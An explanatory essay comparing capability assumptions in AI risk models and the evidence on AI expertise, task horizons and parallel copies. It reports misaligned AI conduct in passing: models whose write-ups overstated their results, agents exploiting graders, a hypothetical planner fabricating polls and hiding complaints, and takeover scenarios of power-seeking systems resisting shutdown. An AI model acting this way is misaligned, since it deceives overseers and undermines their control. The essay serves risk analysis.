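# Capability assumptions in AI risk models: expert-level performance, long-horizon planning and parallel copies

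## The three assumptions and the risk models that use them

A risk model for artificial intelligence (AI) is an explicit chain of assumptions and inferences from what AI systems can do to how much harm could follow. The harm differs between models and may be an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, a seizure of power by a small group, or the loss of human control over AI. Many models nevertheless assume that future systems will match the best human experts, carry out plans lasting weeks or longer, and run as millions of copies at once. Each of these is a capability assumption, a premise about what AI systems can do. Premises about what the systems would be inclined to do, and what people would let them do, are separate.

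*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, sets out such a chain in six links. The argument is that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan, at an affordable cost (1), and will have strong incentives to do so (2). It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (3). Some deployed systems will then seek power with serious effects, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total (4). This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (5), and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (6). Each link is conditional on the ones before it. Only link 1 is purely a capability assumption, so someone who accepts it can still reject the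 conclusion by rejecting a later link.

### Agents, copies and the dimensions of harm

An AI model, as distinct from a risk model, is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, such as text, into an output. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as the ability to run code or send messages, that takes actions in pursuit of a task. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. Many copies of a trained model can run at once, and adding one costs little compared with training. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares this with Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but is cheap to run on one more computer. Copies of one model start with the same skills and usually the same blind spots, so their judgments are not independent.

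Harm has a speed (how quickly it could arrive), a scale (how many people or systems it could reach at once) and a severity (how bad it would be, and how reversible). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example of a change in scale. One person today can use a car as a weapon, and with enough automation one person might use a fleet of cars. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) On speed, they find it plausible that AI systems able to automate AI research would set off a feedback loop, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice a problem and react.

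Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and deliberately leave the threshold open. The permanent destruction of humanity would qualify, but a fatal self-driving car crash would not, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. They think society, not an AI company, should decide where to draw the line between these cases.

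These dimensions can vary independently, so a single figure for "risk" does not show how harms differ. A faulty software agent could take down payment systems on several continents within an hour, but do damage that engineers repair within days. A gradual handover of decisions to AI systems could take decades and be impossible to undo.

### The assumptions in one sentence each

- Expertise: AI systems will do the tasks that matter for a given harm at least as well as the best human experts.
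- Planning: AI agents will form plans that take weeks or longer, carry them out, and revise them while keeping the same aim.
- Numbers: millions of copies of such a system will run at once, separately or together.

None of these assumptions can be tested as stated. Expert-level performance means doing a task at least as well as a stated group of skilled humans under stated conditions, so whether an AI system qualifies can depend on which group is chosen. It also depends on the task, because a system can be far better than human experts at one task and worse than them at another. Performance on judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, is especially hard to assess because nobody can check success quickly or automatically.

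The closest available measure of long-horizon planning is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It doesn't measure planning directly. Long-horizon planning requires holding on to an aim while circumstances change, and a model might finish a well-specified programming task that would take a person a month without having to do that.

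The effective workforce of a group of copies is the number of human experts who would produce the same combined output, after allowing for duplicated work and the effort of coordination. This is a more useful measure than the number of copies because adding workers usually increases output less than proportionally. Economic models represent this shortfall, called the parallelization penalty, with an exponent λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many workers would produce ten times as much.

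### Supposing a system exists and predicting that it will

A capability assumption can be a stipulation ("suppose that such a system exists") or a forecast that such a system will exist by some date. The two are worded similarly, and many arguments about AI risk are confused because one side is attacking a forecast while the other is defending a stipulation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses both a stipulation and a forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asks the reader to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. Amodei's separate forecast is more guarded. AI of this kind could be one to two years away or considerably further off, and Amodei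 assumes "a decent chance" that it arrives in one to two years and a very strong chance that it arrives within the next few. Showing that 2027 is too early would weaken the forecast but wouldn't affect the thought experiment.

A little notation helps. Let C be the event that systems with the assumed capabilities exist by a given date, and H the event that the harm occurs. Then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C).

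A risk model that assumes certain AI capabilities estimates only P(H | C), the probability of harm given that systems with those capabilities exist. Test results and trends in AI performance bear mainly on P(C), the probability that such systems exist. For illustration, if a risk model estimates a 20% chance of harm given such systems, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that they will exist by the date in question, the probability that they exist and the harm occurs is 6%. Quoting the 20% as "the risk" would overstate this joint probability more than threefold. The total risk also includes harm in the case where such systems don't exist, since weaker systems can do damage too. Shah and colleagues write that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level of capability marks the point where the danger begins.

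Scenarios are harder to classify. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) narrates month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, so it is intended as a forecast. But it follows one path among many, and it is set in the year the group thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their median dates for AGI were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, because a probability distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. In November 2025 the group added a note to the top of *AI 2027* to prevent readers from mistaking the most likely year for the median.

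Karnofsky, by contrast, reasons from a stated premise that people consistently build AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that those systems coordinate with each other to try to overthrow humanity. This premise assumes motive and coordination as well as capabilities. Karnofsky asks only whether such an attempt could succeed.

### What five models assume

Carlsmith calls the systems in link 1 "APS" systems, after three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans on some set of tasks which, at a high level of performance, "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. Agentic planning means that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those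 models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

The report gives examples of what does and does not count as agentic planning and strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans agentically but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as an agentic planner if it does not use the plan to choose its own actions. A strategically aware system could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it stopped its operators from switching it off, and would use the same understanding when it planned.

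Amodei takes his definition of "powerful AI" from his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and summarizes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker could, such as typing, clicking, joining calls and going online. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies, each of which absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless the physical world or other software slows it down. The copies can work on unrelated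 tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

The table sets these two definitions beside the other three models.

| Model | Expertise | Planning | Numbers | Stipulation or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021, updated 2022) | Better than the best humans on some set of tasks that confer power | Makes and executes plans with an understanding of power; objectives need not be long-term | No number | Definition, with a separate estimate of the date |
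| Karnofsky (2022) | About human level: whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do | "Human-like" | Several hundred million copies for about a year each | Stipulation |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Best human coder by March 2027; better than any human at AI research by September; far better at every cognitive task by December | Software tasks worth years of human work, at 80% reliability, by March 2027 | 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, later 300,000 at about 50 times | Forecast in the form of a single scenario |
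| Shah and colleagues (2025) | 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No duration; long-horizon goals make misalignment harder to address | No number; "much larger scales and speeds" | Illustrative level, which they find plausible by 2030 |
| Amodei (2026) | Above a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields | Tasks of hours, days or weeks without supervision | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed; 50 million in the thought experiment | Stipulation, with a separate forecast |

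The entries under expertise differ in breadth as well as in level of skill. Carlsmith requires superiority only on some tasks that confer power, so a system that outperformed every human hacker and propagandist would qualify even if it were bad at chemistry. Amodei requires superiority across most relevant fields, so the same system would not qualify. Karnofsky requires only the abilities of a human remote worker and attributes the danger to huge numbers of copies. A single copy would not outperform the best humans at any task, so it would lack advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. A large group of copies might have it, since Carlsmith allows a system to consist of many smaller systems that interact.

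The standard that Shah and colleagues adopt is much lower than a Nobel laureate's, though the two sound similar. In a profession with a million skilled members, ten thousand people are in the top hundredth, and very few of them will ever win a Nobel Prize. *AI 2027* has no fixed standard, because in its story AI systems acquire skills in sequence. Its first automated programmers surpass every human coder while "research taste", the sense of which experiment to run next, still lags. Three months later the company's best human researchers still add value, and removing the humans would slow research by 50%. This unevenness makes the scenario easier to compare with real systems than a definition that requires every skill at once.

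Carlsmith concedes that his threshold is imprecise and that it leans towards being necessary for danger, not sufficient. Some systems that meet it might pose no great threat, even in aggregate, so meeting it would be weak evidence of catastrophe. He has not heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient and doubts that one exists. He seems right, and the lack of such a threshold explains much of the spread in the table. Amodei's definition leans towards being sufficient. A country of geniuses would alarm almost anyone, but serious harm could well arrive before any system satisfied every clause of the definition, so showing that today's AI falls short of it is weak evidence of safety.

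The risk models differ in what they mean by long-horizon planning. Amodei's hours, days or weeks are the length of a task given to the system, whereas Shah and colleagues are concerned with how far ahead the system's own goal extends. An agent could handle month-long tasks without having any goal that outlasts them. Shah and colleagues' short-horizon examples include an assistant that flatters its users by agreeing with them. Their long-horizon examples include a system that helps to plan a city, settles on a layout it considers optimal, fabricates polls in favour of it and hides the complaints. They regard misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, as harder to address in the long-horizon case and more likely to lead to severe harm. Carlsmith requires neither long tasks nor long-term goals. Planning towards a single action is enough, and the system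 need not have ongoing aims between tasks. His first link therefore does not contain the planning assumption in its usual form, although the later links, where systems gain and keep power, seem to need something like it.

The number of copies means little without their speed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about 250,000 copies when it acquires its own "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in June 2027. Amodei uses the same phrase for a population of 50 million, 200 times as many. Speed closes part of the gap. The scenario later has 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, which do as much thinking in a day as 15 million people. Amodei's thought experiment allows each copy ten actions for every human action, so his 50 million copies match 500 million people. Multiplying copies by speed slightly overstates the larger population's advantage, because when each step in a task must wait for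 the last, faster copies finish the task sooner but additional copies do not.

Progress increases far less than the number of copies, even when the copies work faster than humans. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's first 200,000 automated coders are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they speed up the company's progress on algorithms only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. The scenario's systems also have to learn to cooperate. Large organizations made up of copies of an earlier model, Agent-2, are not very effective, and OpenBrain trains its successor on research problems that a thousand copies must tackle together. Amodei includes the ability to collaborate in his definition and Karnofsky assumes it in his premise, so anyone who uses a number of copies from either essay is also assuming that the copies can work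 together.

The five models also apply their assumptions to different risks. Carlsmith and Karnofsky are concerned with AI systems that disempower humanity. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misalignment and on misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Amodei considers five classes of risk from the same stipulated country: its own hostile aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. A capability that is essential to one of these risks may be unnecessary for another. For example, a terrorist who needs expert help with a weapon supplies the long-term plan himself, and may need only one copy of the AI.

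In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate "intelligence" into capability and power, and they deny that capability alone confers power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between an increase in capability and its effect on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them.

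## Deciding what "expert-level" means and testing it

To call an AI system expert-level, a modeller has to choose which humans to compare it with, which tasks count, and how much time, money and help each side may use. Changing any of these choices can change whether the same system qualifies. Few risk models specify all of them, so readers often have to fill in the missing ones before they can apply a test result to the model.

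### Which humans

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defines each performance level by comparison with people. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults, not the whole population.

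A claim that a model "has reached expert level" could refer to any of several groups. On this scale, one skilled adult in ten is an expert, but in risk models "the best human experts" usually means a few people in each field. Shah and colleagues use the 99th percentile, which is one level above "expert" on the scale.

A sensible way to choose the level of expertise is to ask who could cause the harm today. If an ordinary professional could, and the harm is limited mainly because few of them want to cause it, an AI at the level of the median professional is already a concern. If only a few dozen specialists could, the 99th percentile may be too low. If nobody has ever managed it, matching the best person alive would not be enough without some further advantage, such as speed or numbers.

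The people in a test may also be a poor sample of the group they represent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. It has acknowledged that its human testers had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that human success rates, even imperfectly measured, are a better standard than a fixed success rate, because people fail at long tasks too. A model's horizon would then be the task length at which its success rate drops to the human rate.

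*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a follow-up about Claude Opus 4.5, now an old Anthropic model, shows how fragile such a comparison can be. The figure in the title equals about 844,000 years, but it falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks. Both figures mark where Claude's success curve crosses the human one, not the length of a job that Claude could do. When the two curves run close together, a small shift in one can move the crossing point enormously. The same change in the human baseline moved the estimated date at which AI would reach human level only from early 2026 to late 2026. A rough human baseline is therefore less of a problem for a risk model that uses a date than for one that depends on whether a particular system is at human level now.

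### Which tasks

Carlsmith counts only tasks that confer power, such as hacking and military strategy, while Shah and colleagues count a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues' definition is better suited to questions about employment. It includes a lot of work that has no bearing on catastrophe, such as logo design, and doing that work badly doesn't make a system safer. It can also leave out the skills that matter most to a particular harm. For example, making a biological weapon requires some laboratory work, and much of the skill involved is manual.

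Averages over many tasks also hide how uneven, or "jagged", an AI system's capability can be, even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform in its own AI research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A modeller could not work out from a single score for "AI research ability" which of these jobs an agent could take over.

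Models with uneven capabilities may also be unable to learn on the job. The research group Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game in which one playthrough of the tested part takes people two to four hours and mastery can take dozens. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes. Across 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, showed no improvement and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. A test that gives a model each task only once could easily miss this weakness, and people in most professions become experts through repeated practice.

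### Under what conditions

Morris and colleagues judge a system by its potential, whether or not anyone has put it to use. That suits a risk model, since an attacker may find a use that ordinary customers have not. But a system's potential depends on its resources, and internet access, specialist software, a second model that checks the work, or permission to try a hundred times can turn a failure into a success. A fair comparison would give the human the same resources, though for some risks fairness doesn't matter, because an attacker who can run an agent a hundred times will do so even if no human gets a hundred attempts.

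The conditions should include cost because expert performance can be too expensive to use. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days. Unlike a lone criminal, a government or a large company could pay this to get expert work done faster.

Outside evaluators rarely control all the test conditions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. That evidence is a reasonable basis for comparing a model with its predecessors, but not for claiming that it beats the best researchers alive, which would require recruiting some of them to compare against it.

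Once a modeller has made all these choices, they can write the assumption as a testable prediction, such as "By the end of 2027, an agent with internet access and a budget of $1,000 will break into a well-defended company network within a week in at least half of its attempts, and the top 1% of professional security testers, given the same week, will do no better." If the prediction were only that "AI will be an expert hacker", people could disagree indefinitely about whether it had come true.

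### Where AI already matches or beats experts

Mathematics provides the most striking evidence for the assumption. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that no mathematician had been able to settle since Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. "The best person alive" is therefore too low a yardstick for this task. How much the people involved contributed matters little to a model of misuse, where a person directs the AI anyway, but it matters more to a model in which AI acts alone.

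Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as famous successes. An unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems in October 2026, but it had received about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That is roughly 9%. A user who needs one particular theorem would find such a system unreliable, while one who would be happy with any of the 4,000 would find it astonishing. In risk models, the same difference applies between an attacker who must get into one specific hospital's network and one who will accept any hospital's.

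The evidence from programming covers more tasks and includes results from people who attempted the same ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans whom METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. (Optimization tasks involve improving a measurable quantity, such as a program's speed.) This is good evidence that models have reached the level of skilled professionals on such work. It is weaker evidence that they match the very best programmers, because METR did not select the people it tested for being the best in the world.

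AI research offers similar results where the goal is a number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat expert humans, including making a small language model train faster and using weaker models to train stronger ones. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had reached this goal by September. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

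The company Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled ones already in the literature. This counts against calling the agents original researchers. The result is less reassuring about harm, because an attacker who combines known techniques well may not need a new one.

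### Where judgment falls short

METR's November 2026 tests included tasks that call for judgment and have no automatic score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring arguments.

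Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Either way, the models have improved but remain weak. To judge whether they are below expert level, we would also want to know how many human researchers' designs the same staff would find useful, since most ideas for experiments are not very good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

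Epoch AI tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement is not clean evidence that they were more inventive.

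The human standard in this test is very demanding. The method was worth copying because it worked, and the comparison leaves out the many researchers who tried to improve training in the same period and failed. A score of 15% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol fell well short of a successful piece of research, but a typical researcher with the same budget might also have scored 15%, or zero.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, its own computer and access to the open web. It could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions,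 then graded what the agent wrote as they would grade a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and the research directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as findings. Their two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though one got 3 out of 4 for originality.

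The agents' logs are more informative than the grades. The agents could see their budgets and were encouraged to use them, yet both spent less than half of their model budget. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and did not redesign the experiments. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

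This is strong evidence of a particular weakness, but it reveals little about the weakness's extent. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had only six days for work that had taken the human authors months, but they stopped with hours to spare, so lack of time probably did not hold them back. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is an unlikely explanation. The repeat does not show how models released since then would do.

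Some earlier results suggested the opposite. An AI system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major conference in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such acceptances because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. The criticism seems fair, and it is another reason to ask how many attempts were made whenever someone reports that AI has done expert work.

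### Why training favours tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, is a plausible cause of the pattern. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In programming, the score can come from running the code against tests. In mathematics, it can come from comparing the final answer with the known one or from a program that checks proofs. Developers can collect millions of these scores quickly and at little expense.

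Choosing a research direction gives a much poorer training signal. It may take months to find out whether the choice was good, each choice produces only one outcome, and a good direction can fail through bad luck. Developers can have people or other models grade the choice immediately, but training then rewards whatever impresses the grader, which may be confident writing.

In a separate analysis of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, in which models solve machine-learning problems without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that format. Epoch AI says its data on the fourth measure covers only about a year before the current type of model appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The result is consistent with the explanation but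 does not prove it.

People disagree about how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Training may have produced only narrow skills. Or judgment may be improving too, but more slowly and from a lower starting point, as the change in METR's ratings over the past year suggests. The second explanation looks somewhat better supported, though a year of ratings on one kind of task is limited evidence.

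Risk modelers need to know whether the harmful task itself can be checked. Much of hacking can be, because an attempt to break into a test system visibly succeeds or fails, so AI will probably reach expert level at hacking early. A plan to take over a government can't be rehearsed thousands of times with a score after each attempt. Work on biological weapons falls in between, because a model can check some calculations instantly but laboratory results take days or weeks. A single date for "expert-level AI" is therefore likely to be too late for hacking and too early for planning a government takeover.

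### What tests of paid work measure

Tests of paid work come closer to testing the broad assumption that AI can do whatever professionals do at a computer. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2.

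*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the human's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of the projects.

All these scores are about a year old or more, too old to show what the best models of December 2026 can do. The contrast at launch is still useful, because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other and both compared AI with paid human work. Someone could have concluded from the first alone that AI was nearly level with professionals, or from the second alone that it was almost useless. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary background material and called for a well-defined product such as a report or spreadsheet. Many of the freelance projects instead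 required several kinds of files that had to work together, and one corrupt or missing file could make the whole project unacceptable.

Neither test's tasks were chosen for their danger. A high score shows that a system is broadly competent at office work, which is relevant to Karnofsky's premise of AI that can do any remote job, but it is only indirect evidence that the system can do what Carlsmith's list requires. A low score is even less informative about danger, because failing to animate a logo lowers a system's average without making it less capable of a cyberattack.

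### One weak skill among ten

Uneven capability supports two opposite arguments. One is that a serious weakness will stop a system from carrying out a complicated harmful project. The other is that harm requires only some skills, so weaknesses in other skills are irrelevant. A small calculation shows when each argument is right.

Suppose a project needs ten skills, one for each of ten steps, and succeeds only if every step does. An expert succeeds at a step 95% of the time. The AI matches this in nine skills but succeeds only 20% of the time in the tenth. Assume for simplicity that success at one step does not affect the chances at another. The AI's average success rate across the skills is then 87.5%, which is close to the expert rate. But its chance of completing the project is only about 13%, compared with about 60% for someone expert in all ten skills, because it usually fails at the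 tenth step.

| What happens at the tenth step | Calculation | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| The AI must do it alone, with one try | 0.95⁹ × 0.20 | 13% |
| A human expert or a reliable tool does it | 0.95⁹ × 0.95 | 60% |
| Such help is available half the time | 0.95⁹ × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) | 36% |
| The AI does it alone, but may try ten times and can recognize success | 0.95⁹ × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) | 56% |
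| The project turns out not to need it | 0.95⁹ | 63% |

When the tenth skill is essential and nobody else can supply it, the weakness cuts the chance of success from 60% to 13%, but the harm is still possible. Someone who could make five independent attempts at the whole project would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the earlier failures alerted nobody. The objection is decisive only if the AI's success rate at the weak step is close to zero or if a single failure ends the attempt permanently.

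Help from a person or a tool removes nearly all of the protection. Such help is normal in misuse, where a human is already involved and may have the skill the AI lacks. A scientist with good judgment and too few assistants would gain a great deal from agents like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which could do the engineering but not decide what was worth doing. In a model where AI acts against human wishes, the AI would first have to get that help by paying or deceiving someone, which adds a step that could fail.

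Allowing ten tries, as in that row of the table, gets around the problem only under two conditions, which judgment tasks often fail to meet. The AI must recognize when it has succeeded, and its attempts must differ enough that one failure does not predict the next. If each revision of those research papers had been an independent try with a 20% chance of success, the agents would have had about a 0.5% chance of failing 24 times in a row. They failed in dozens of rounds because they kept returning to the same approach. Repetition helps far more with a step like breaking into a computer, where success is obvious and a new attempt can start from scratch.

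Anyone who replies that harm needs only some skills also has to specify which ones. Suppose that only five of the ten matter. If the weak skill is not among them, the AI succeeds 77% of the time, and if it is, 16%. The two cases would be equally likely if the five were picked at random, but an attacker will prefer a plan that avoids the AI's weakness if one exists. Carlsmith's definition, which requires only some skills, is therefore reasonable as a warning sign, but meeting it doesn't show that any particular plan would work. To show that, a modeller has to list the plan's steps, find the unavoidable step that the AI is worst at, and ask who or what else could do it.

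If the AI needs help from human experts, the number of experts limits how many projects can go ahead at once. A thousand copies of the AI that all need help from the same ten people cannot complete a thousand projects in the time one copy would take to complete one.

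## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

Most of the evidence on the planning assumption comes from METR's time horizons, and forecasters rely heavily on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group behind *AI 2027* calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The way METR calculates a time horizon affects the result, especially for the strongest models, so anyone who uses one in a risk model needs to know the method.

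### From timed humans to a horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and are paid to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If a task has no usable human times, an expert estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

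An agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or fail, and reviewers look for passes the agent got by exploiting the program.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that here runs downhill from near-certain success to near-certain failure. METR chooses h and β to make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

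T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. A model with h of 12 hours and β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. With β of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours, although the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours.

### What a horizon does not tell you

A time horizon measures task difficulty in hours, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

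A model with a 12-hour horizon may succeed consistently at some 12-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which group a task falls into can predict the outcome much better than one who knows only the horizon.

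The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so a 12-hour task on METR's scale may take much less time for the person who normally does it. The horizon also doesn't measure what share of a job AI can do. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that a program can't score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In fields outside software, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

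A long task has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. GPT-4, released two years earlier, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of 2025. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 hours after correcting a mistake that had made its curves too shallow.

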